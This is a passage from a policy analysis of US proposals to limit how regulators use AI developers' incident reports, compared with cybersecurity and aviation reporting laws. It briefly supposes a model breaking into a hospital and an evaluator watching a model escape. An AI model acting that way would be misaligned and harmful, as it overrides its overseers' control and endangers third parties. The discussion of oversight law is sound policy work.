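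Developers would also have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of the safety documents they publish with redactions. Neither the need-to-know rule nor the special records exemption covers these copies, although they contain the details that developers thought too sensitive to publish.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, including internal-use summaries and incident reports, and the bill sets no conditions on how they use them. They could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. They could also use the reports in cases under their states' consumer-protection laws, because the bill preserves generally applicable state law. Alabama's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI in August 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, he could opt in to receive OpenAI's reports before deciding whether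 to issue a subpoena.

The bill does limit some actions that a report might prompt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines using the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's law. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

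A developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If one tried, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

This approach limits what officials can do, whatever information prompted them. The developer doesn't have to trace how a report influenced a decision, because it only has to show that the official took a forbidden action for a forbidden reason. But an official can avoid the limit by giving a different reason.

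| Use of Company A's report | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the reported conduct | Prohibited; officials need independent evidence | Allowed |
| Procurement ban | Mostly allowed, though a formal debarment may be unable to rely on the report | Allowed, unless the ban restricts release of the model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk |
| National-security order | Allowed if another law provides the power; no finding required | If the ground is imminent catastrophic risk, only the Commerce Secretary may act, under the bill's procedures; other grounds unaffected |

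The procedures in the FRONTIER Act would fit well into H.R. 9477. They would give officials a defined way to act on a dangerous report, which the risk-response exception lacks, and the firewall would still keep that report out of a later penalty case.

### Preempting state reporting laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reports, safety disclosures or outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, though a state might have argued that an obligation already in force was not "new." Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the clause as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

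Developers would have filed one federal report instead of three state reports, but any state's attorney general could have asked to see it. The clause didn't address reports that states already held. California could have kept and used its existing reports as before, because the bill restricted only the obligations that states place on developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the federal system of independent assessors would take years to build. The gap would have been shorter for incident reporting. The Under Secretary had 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel, and until then developers might have had no state duty to report and no federal channel to use.

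Obernolte and Trahan had earlier proposed broader but temporary preemption of state laws in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They released the draft on 4 June, and its preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but let states regulate activities after a model's deployment, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

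The draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the sponsors left it out of the FRONTIER Act. The July bill invited members of the public to report incidents and let state attorneys general receive those reports too, but it would not have protected an employee whose employer learned of the report.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and that the new version doesn't preempt stronger state laws. Any federal firewall would therefore have to address the reports that developers file with states, which H.R. 9477 currently doesn't do.

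### A voluntary database

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would let companies, researchers and civil society groups voluntarily report incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and doesn't punish AI developers. The institute would publish a database that anonymized "those affected" unless they agreed to be named. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

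It is unclear whether "those affected" includes the developer. If a researcher reported that Company A's model had broken into a hospital, the database might conceal the hospital's name but still identify the model. The submissions would be exempt from public-records laws, and submitting them would not waive trade-secret protection or any privilege. But no clause would stop a regulator from using the submissions. A company that didn't trust the government could choose not to submit anything, but it could not stop others from reporting on it.

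Other parts of the bill are compulsory and much more intrusive. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency might then discover a dangerous capability that the developer had declined to report, and the bill does not limit how the government may use what the agency learns.

### Where the bills stand

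Neither H.R. 9477 nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills or parts of the same legislative effort had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

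That count covers AI bills in general, so it is better evidence of how fast the House moves than of whether incident reporting will pass.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill but had not published a text. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Such proof would help anyone suing a developer for negligence, so limits on its use would matter at least as much as limits on the use of incident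 reports.

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to set binding safety standards and leave states free to go further. In its letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition also called for mandatory independent audits but did not ask for limits on how officials could use the results. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

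Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats will control, according to Hashim and colleagues. Besides the revised FRONTIER Act, Hashim and colleagues describe two new proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan House draft.

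The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The firewall in H.R. 9477 protects information that a developer submits, so copying it into such a law might not be enough. An evaluator who watched a model escape would know about the incident before the company submitted anything.

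## Cybersecurity reporting laws in the United States

Three federal statutes, passed in 2002, 2015 and 2022, limit what officials may do with information companies provide about their own security problems. The firewall in H.R. 9477 resembles the 2022 law, which covers the reporting of cyberattacks. Most of this information now goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the cybersecurity agency), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

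To compare the three, suppose that hackers enter a gas pipeline company's network through an account that the company should have closed months earlier. The government wants to warn other pipeline companies quickly, but the company would prefer not to tell a regulator about the account.

### The 2002 act

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as pipelines and power grids. The President had proposed an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. A House committee expanded it considerably and added some of the protections industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

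Under the final text in the U.S. Code (2024), federal officials may use a submission only for the act's purposes, which concern protecting infrastructure, or to investigate and prosecute crimes. They may also disclose it to Congress and its audit office, the GAO. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody, including a private plaintiff, may use it "directly" in a civil case without the company's written consent.

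The word "directly" suggests that Congress was willing to allow derivative use in civil cases. A regulator couldn't quote the pipeline company's description of the old account, but it might read the description and then demand the access logs. The limit on purposes suggests the opposite, because preparing a civil penalty case is hardly one of the act's purposes. The company could make a good argument that federal officials may not use its submission even as a lead in a civil case. It couldn't make that argument against a prosecutor, who may use the submission itself.

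A company can also easily fail to qualify for the protection. It has to mark the document with a statement that it expects protection and send it to the Department of Homeland Security rather than, for example, its usual regulator. The definition of "voluntary" in the U.S. Code excludes anything that the department compelled, that was submitted during regulatory proceedings, or that was used as a basis for granting a license or permit.

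A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authorization faces up to a year in prison and must be dismissed. These penalties cover disclosure but not misuse, and the statute gives the company no right to sue.

### The 2015 act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a much narrower range of information. It protects "cyber threat indicators," which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that distributes malware, and "defensive measures" against attacks. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that follows the act's procedures is immune from lawsuits over the sharing. Companies may also exchange indicators with one another without breaking antitrust law.

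The act has a limited-purpose clause. According to the U.S. Code, federal officials may use the information "solely" for these purposes:

- cybersecurity, including identifying threats and vulnerabilities;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- responding to serious threats to children, including by prosecution;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting offenses that arise from those specific threats, as well as computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and trade-secret theft.

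A separate sentence prohibits every other use.

The act also has a firewall clause, which bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities," including through an enforcement action, though the information may inform regulations on the security of information systems. A regulator could argue that a company with illegally weak security wasn't acting lawfully and so has no protection. But agencies bring enforcement actions only against conduct they consider unlawful, so on that reading the ban on enforcement actions would protect almost nobody. Congress left the word "lawful" out of the similar clause in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

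Indicators can easily contain personal data, such as the name and address of an employee who received a malicious email. The act also has rules for this data, which mainly protect the employee rather than the company. Companies and agencies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. Federal guidelines must provide for the prompt destruction of personal information that officials know to be unrelated to a permitted use, and must limit how long agencies keep indicators.

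In practice, anonymity may protect the company better than the legal firewall does. The cybersecurity agency runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between computers in real time. The service removes the source's name, and the agency needs a private participant's consent to reveal its identity to other federal agencies, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). A regulator that receives an indicator this way normally doesn't know which company to investigate. Anonymity works here because the address of a malicious server is useful regardless of who found it. An AI incident report is much less useful without the model's name, which identifies the developer.

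### The 2022 act

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, covered critical infrastructure companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

These reports describe the victim's own systems, so they can be much more damaging than indicators. Under the U.S. Code, the cybersecurity agency must make each report available within 24 hours to the appropriate federal agencies, including those responsible for the company's sector. Some of those agencies also regulate the sector. Because many officials will be able to read a report, the act relies on limiting what they do with it.

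The permitted purposes are close to those from 2015, but also include investigating and prosecuting offenses that arise out of the reported incident. The firewall bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate the company, including through an enforcement action. As in 2015, reports may still inform cybersecurity regulations.

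The word "solely" could weaken the firewall considerably. Suppose a pipeline regulator reads the company's report, and a newspaper later describes the old account. The regulator then has a second source, so the firewall probably no longer covers that fact. If the regulator instead uses its own powers to demand the access logs before the article appears, the company can argue that the regulator used the report to begin an enforcement action. But the act doesn't require the regulator to prove that it had another reason to ask, as prosecutors must under *Kastigar*.

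A regulator can also exempt itself from the firewall, which doesn't bind a government body that "expressly allows" companies to satisfy that body's own reporting rules by filing with the cybersecurity agency. This exception is sensible, because the regulator would otherwise have received its own report and been free to use it, and companies save time by filing once. But the exception depends only on whether the regulator allows this. Read literally, it would let a regulator use a company's report to the agency even if the company also filed separately with the regulator.

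Even then, an evidentiary privilege like the one in H.R. 9477 would keep the report, and records created solely to prepare it, out of discovery and any trial or hearing. The regulator could learn about the old account from the report but would have to prove its case with the logs. The privilege isn't limited to cases against the company, so prosecutors may use a report to find the hackers but apparently can't use it as evidence at their trial.

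It is less clear how far the act protects the company from prosecution. Suppose its executives had lied to investors about the break-in. The act lets the government use a report to prosecute an offense that arises out of the reported incident, and a criminal case may not count as regulating the company. Prosecutors could probably use the report as a lead, though the privilege would keep it out of court.

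The act is clearer than other laws about voluntary disclosures. A company that adds information the rule doesn't require, or reports an incident it didn't have to report, gets the same protection as for a compulsory report. The company therefore has no reason to limit its report to the legal minimum.

### The subpoena route

How well facts are protected can depend on how the cybersecurity agency gets them. If the agency's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident, the director may first ask the company about it. According to the U.S. Code, the answer has the same protection as a report filed on time. If the company doesn't answer within 72 hours, or answers inadequately, the director may issue a subpoena.

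The limits on how the government may use a company's reports do not cover information the company hands over under the subpoena. If that information might justify a regulatory enforcement action or a criminal prosecution, the director may send it to the US attorney general or the relevant federal regulator to use for that purpose. A company that ignores the subpoena can face a civil suit and then punishment for contempt of court.

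| How officials learn about the old account | Can a federal regulator use the information to punish the company? |
|---|---|
| The company reports it, as required or voluntarily | No, unless the regulator accepts these reports in place of its own |
| The company missed the deadline but answers the first request | No, with the same exception |
| The company hands it over under a subpoena | Yes, if the director refers it |
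| The regulator finds out independently | Yes |

This gives a company a strong reason to answer the first request fully. An evasive answer could lead to a subpoena, and the firewall would not protect the missing information when the company handed it over.

Companies have much less reason to report on time. If the pipeline company discovers the break-in on 1 June, says nothing, and gives a complete answer when the director asks in August, the firewall protects it as fully as if it had reported within 72 hours. The act sets no fine for missing the deadline, so a company that thinks the government may never find out can wait for the director's request. While it waits, the hackers may use the same method on other pipelines.

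There is a reasonable case for giving companies a second chance, because early in an investigation a company may not know whether an incident is serious enough to report. The act requires the director to take that difficulty into account. A fine for unjustified delay would keep the second chance while discouraging companies from waiting. Congress could also reserve full protection for companies that report before they are asked, but a company that had already missed the deadline would then have more reason to stay silent.

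These incentives are still untested because companies don't have to report until the cybersecurity agency's rule takes effect. GAO reported in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security planned to issue the final rule by October 2025. SC Media reported that the department missed its statutory deadline and that a shutdown of the department caused further delay. The agency sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes the White House review as a chance for companies to press for changes. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, the agency has added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing incident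 form.

### Did protection lead companies to share more?

With no compulsory reports to study, the best evidence comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016 under the 2015 act. In September 2024, the Homeland Security inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The inspector general's 2025 report has figures for a longer period:

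| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

These totals are weak evidence of how companies in general behave, because one or two participants supply most of the indicators. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022, which accounts for nearly all of that year's fall. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the service, according to the inspector general's 2024 findings as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators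 available to all participants and 83 percent of those in a separate collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

The number of participants is a better measure of willingness to share, though some participants only receive indicators. Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, and the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The auditors blamed inadequate outreach by the cybersecurity agency. According to The Record, they also found in 2024 that the agency couldn't account in detail for the $31 million it spent on information sharing in 2021 and the $35 million it spent in 2022.

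Some companies may have found the indicators unhelpful. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already reported limited progress in improving their quality during 2019 and 2020. For the 2025 report, auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied, all private, called the service useful. With a response rate of 7 percent, the survey can't explain why others left.

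Participation nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020 and then fell by about two-thirds. The rules stayed much the same throughout, and Congress didn't weaken the legal protections, so something else must have caused most of the change. Companies might still have shared even less without the protections, but the figures cover no period without them, so they don't show whether this is true.

Many companies also seem to distrust the protections or not know about them. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) compiled audits of seven departments and offices. The Justice Department's auditors reported that some companies thought cooperating with law enforcement could have negative regulatory consequences. Some companies also believed that sharing threat information could raise antitrust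 problems. The 2015 act had already addressed both fears. The fear of regulatory consequences is partly reasonable, though, because FBI agents who help a company after an attack may see much more than the indicators the act protects.

This is weak evidence about AI incident reports, because an indicator mostly describes the attacker, while an incident report describes what the company did wrong. If protections matter at all, they should matter more for incident reports. The 2022 act will provide a better test only if auditors compare how many companies report, how quickly and in how much detail.

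### Have officials broken the limits?

The joint audit reports no breach of the 2015 act's limits on use. The inspectors general concluded that all seven bodies had used and shared the information appropriately in 2023 and 2024.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed policies and tested examples where they thought it necessary, but they don't list searching regulators' case files for signs that someone had relied on an indicator. They also defined appropriate use as using the information to mitigate a threat, so they were mostly checking whether agencies used it for its main purpose.

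A more worrying gap is that the Justice Department doesn't count how often officials use shared information to prosecute the crimes listed in the act, although the act requires the inspectors general to report this. Department officials said that evidence in a case may come from several sources, so they can't credit a case solely to shared information. Senior prosecutors of computer intrusions generally couldn't recall any case in which shared information had served as evidence, but their answer doesn't cover derivative use, in which shared information leads investigators to other evidence.

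Prosecuting those crimes is a permitted use, so a missing count doesn't mean anyone broke the law. But if the Justice Department can't trace its permitted uses of the reports, an auditor would struggle to find a forbidden one. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring agencies to record who opens each report and why, and to note when a report contributes to an investigation.

The joint audit doesn't cover the 2002 act, and no agency yet holds compulsory reports under the 2022 act that it could misuse.

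### The 2015 act expires

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after about ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Companies sharing information after that date lost immunity from lawsuits, exemptions from antitrust and public-records laws, and limits on how regulators could use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025).

Congress has since extended the act three times, always briefly:

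- On 12 November 2025, the bill that ended the government shutdown extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*
- By April 2026, Congress had moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk.
- A stopgap funding bill then moved it to 11 December 2026, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

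The act is therefore in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire within days. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse, which most likely occurred between the January deadline and the next extension.

The act has faced repeated deadlines despite support for renewing it. The White House wants a ten-year renewal (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Banks, utilities and other industries want protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists on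 adding a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Because the act expires, he can demand something in return for letting it continue, whereas he would need a majority to change a permanent law.

It is uncertain how much the first lapse reduced sharing, because the audited figures stop at the end of 2024. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep the sharing platform running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). Shortly before the lapse, officials had told the inspector general that expiry would probably reduce the number of indicators, and that they would then have to consider whether the service was still worth about $1 million a month.

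*Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* described new uncertainty after the lapse about companies' authority to share information and their liability for doing so. Even after the first extension, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to prepare for another lapse and reconsider how they shared information.

Information that companies had already shared was much better protected. A savings clause, reproduced in the U.S. Code, keeps the act's provisions in effect for information obtained before the expiry date. Regulators therefore could not start using ten years of indicators on 1 October 2025 to investigate the companies that had supplied them.

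A company that shared an indicator during the six-week gap couldn't know in October 2025 whether Congress would revive the act, or on what terms. The amended text appears to cover the gap retroactively, because it describes one unbroken period starting in December 2015.

### Expiry dates in a reporting law

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, which is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI. It does the least harm when sharing is voluntary, as under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, because a company that loses its legal protection can stop sharing.

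A developer with a legal duty to report would have no such choice. If the firewall expired and the duty didn't, the developer would have to keep reporting its failures to the government, and officials could use every new report against it. Legislators could avoid this by making the duty and the firewall expire on the same day. The public would lose the reports during a lapse, but that loss would give Congress a strong reason to act. If legislators want the duty to be permanent, they should make the firewall permanent too.

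If the law has an expiry date, it also needs a savings clause that continues to protect reports filed before that date. Otherwise, a developer that files in the law's last year has to assume its protection will end within months, and may disclose less.

Drafters should also check whether their law relies on other laws that may expire. The 2022 act has no expiry date, but it defines some of its permitted uses by reference to the list of crimes in the 2015 act, and it relies on that act's procedures for protecting personal information. If the 2015 act lapses again on 11 December, a court would probably treat the list of crimes as still part of the 2022 act. Congress could have avoided the doubt by copying the full list into the 2022 act.

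## Aviation safety reports in the United States

The cybersecurity laws let regulators read a company's report but restrict how they use it. American aviation adds another protection, because the regulator never learns who filed most of the reports it benefits from. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have reported their own mistakes to NASA. NASA removes their names before it shares anything with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine these workers or suspend their licenses.

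### Why the FAA's own program failed

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. United had also told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to a former director of NASA's safety reporting system quoted by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

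The FAA started its own reporting program in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people who promptly reported an incident, or anyone else involved, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. Hardly anyone used this generous safe harbor. The former director said that the FAA received no reports in the first six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that the number of reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, so the FAA probably received some later.

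Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. Many who had helped with an earlier FAA study of near misses believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting program from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the program's immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it ended the program. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the NASA system, writes that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can punish them.

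The main airline pilots' union told the FAA that the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports, and suggested NASA. NASA's researchers were already studying human error in aviation, and the agency had no power to punish pilots. The FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database before pilots' and controllers' organizations would recommend the system to their members. NASA began accepting reports on 15 April 1976.

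### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a chart and descends below the altitude a controller assigned. Nobody is hurt, and the pilot decides to report the mistake to NASA.

A pilot reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) by filling in a form, usually online. The form's identification strip contains the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a chart is confusing, they can send a warning, without the pilot's name, to whoever can correct it, but NASA can't order anyone to act on the warning.

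An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask how the mistake happened. In 1979, about 16 percent of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached the person who filed the report in about 70 percent of those cases. These calls would be impossible if reports were completely anonymous. But analysts are not allowed to check the pilot's account with anyone else, so NASA learns more about what the pilot experienced but can't establish whether the account is accurate.

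The analysts then delete anything else that could identify a person or company. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy, so it has no list of the people who filed.

Finally, NASA destroys the original report. Fewer than 20 percent of reports go into the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, and anyone can search the public version online. A stranger might read about the misread chart there, but if a future administration broke the government's promises and tried to find the pilot, it would have no file to search. Destroying the original combines a retention limit with data minimization.

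### The firewall and the waiver

In 1979, the FAA also added a firewall clause to its regulations. The *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the agency from using the reports "(or information derived therefrom)" in any enforcement action, so it expressly covers derivative use. Unlike *Kastigar*, the rule doesn't specify who must prove where evidence came from, but this matters less when the FAA doesn't know who filed the report.

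The rule excludes accidents and criminal offenses, and NASA tells people not to submit reports about them. If it receives one anyway, it forwards the report with the reporter's name attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department. If the misread chart had led to a collision, the pilot would have had no protection.

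The FAA may also learn about the pilot's mistake from someone else, such as the controller. The firewall doesn't prevent a penalty based on the controller's account, but a separate policy may. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, the agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

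- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot proves that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The pilot uses the returned strip to meet the last condition. The FAA learns that a report exists but can't read the identified version. The waiver is a limited safe harbor. It is easier to remove than the firewall because the circular that grants it doesn't have the force of law.

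Originally, one report extended the waiver to everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Pilots' and controllers' groups replied that people would stop reporting. A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that about 28 percent were blocked because the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

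The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who files, subject to conditions much like today's. Reporting grew to about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This suggests that a broad safe harbor was less important than its defenders had thought. Reynard similarly writes that a system might succeed without waiving penalties but that a limit on using the reports is essential.

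### How many people report, and has NASA kept its promise?

| Period | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| First years | About 400 a month |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025, estimated | 126,000 |

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. The agency's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that about 107,000 of the roughly 126,000 reports NASA receives each year come through airlines, which forward reports that their employees have already given them. Only about 18,900 come directly from individuals. Much of the growth in reports therefore reflects the airlines' own reporting programs, in which the FAA has often also seen the report before NASA receives it.

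The FAA states in its circular that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA said the same when the total was 1.4 million reports. The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it, so neither is an independent source. Still, if the FAA had punished a pilot based on a leaked report, the pilot would probably have contested the case and the union would have publicized it. A less visible breach, such as an analyst mentioning a name to a friend at the FAA, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

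### What the reports can't measure

The number of reports can rise even as flying becomes safer. Suppose that near misses fall from 1,000 to 800 a year, while the share that pilots report rises from 10 to 20 percent. NASA would then receive 160 reports instead of 100. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. The actual number fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

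Reporting is also voluntary. Some people who could file reports have never heard of the system, and others file mainly to qualify for the waiver. The FAA therefore advises against using the database to determine trends or distributions, and notes that NASA doesn't verify most reports. The reports are more useful for finding hazards and explaining how people came to make mistakes. A single credible account can show that a runway sign is confusing, even if nobody knows how many pilots have misread it.

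NASA tried to measure rates separately by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 about how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) found the project's design appropriate but identified sampling and other problems that complicated analysis. The National Research Council concluded that nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends, according to Wood's *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009). An AI regulator would have the same difficulty measuring rates. If it received ten incident reports this year and twenty next year, models might have become more dangerous, developers might be monitoring them better, or more developers might simply be obeying the law.

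### When the airline holds the data

In two other programs, the airline keeps information that identifies the people involved. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report mistakes to their employer. A committee, usually with one representative each from the airline, the union and the FAA, decides whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If it accepts the report, the employee normally gets extra training or advice instead of a penalty. Reports involving crimes or intentional disregard for safety don't qualify.

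The other program, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), uses data from aircraft recorders rather than relying on people to report their own mistakes. The airline routinely downloads the data and looks for events such as unusually steep descents. An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the agency from using data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

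| | NASA system | ASAP | FOQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone in aviation | Airline employees | Flight recorders |
| Who holds identified information | NASA, until it returns the strip and destroys the report | Airline, with access for the review committee | Airline |
| Can the FAA punish people using it? | No, except for accidents and crimes | Normally not, if the committee accepts the report | No, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
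| Can it measure rates? | No | No | Yes, for the flights monitored |

An airline that knows which crew made a mistake can retrain that crew, which NASA can't do. But NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, warns that employees may be less frank with an employer and that companies may suppress embarrassing findings. Other airlines may also miss useful warnings if an airline doesn't forward its reports, as they missed United's in 1974.

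Two other laws keep information from these programs secret. Under 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA can designate companies' voluntary submissions as protected. It then generally may not disclose them, though it may still do so to correct safety problems or assist criminal investigations. In 2012, Congress added 49 U.S.C. 44735, which exempts voluntary submissions from ASAP, FOQA and similar programs from public-records requests. The exemption doesn't cover information that another law requires a company to submit, so a similar one would not protect mandatory AI incident reports. Neither law restricts how FAA officials use the information internally, and the limits on punishment come from each program's rules.

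### Crash victims in court

Courts have reached different decisions when families of crash victims have asked for employees' earlier safety reports, which may show that an airline knew about a problem.

In December 1995, an American Airlines flight hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. In the lawsuits that followed, American refused to hand over 23 documents from its ASAP program, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997). The judge had earlier rejected a general privilege for companies' critical analysis of themselves, but on reconsideration he recognized a limited privilege for the ASAP material.

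A Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. The victims' families wanted ASAP reports to help show that lax practices at the airline had contributed to the crash. In February 2008, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky ruled against Comair in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008), and the airline handed over the reports the following month.

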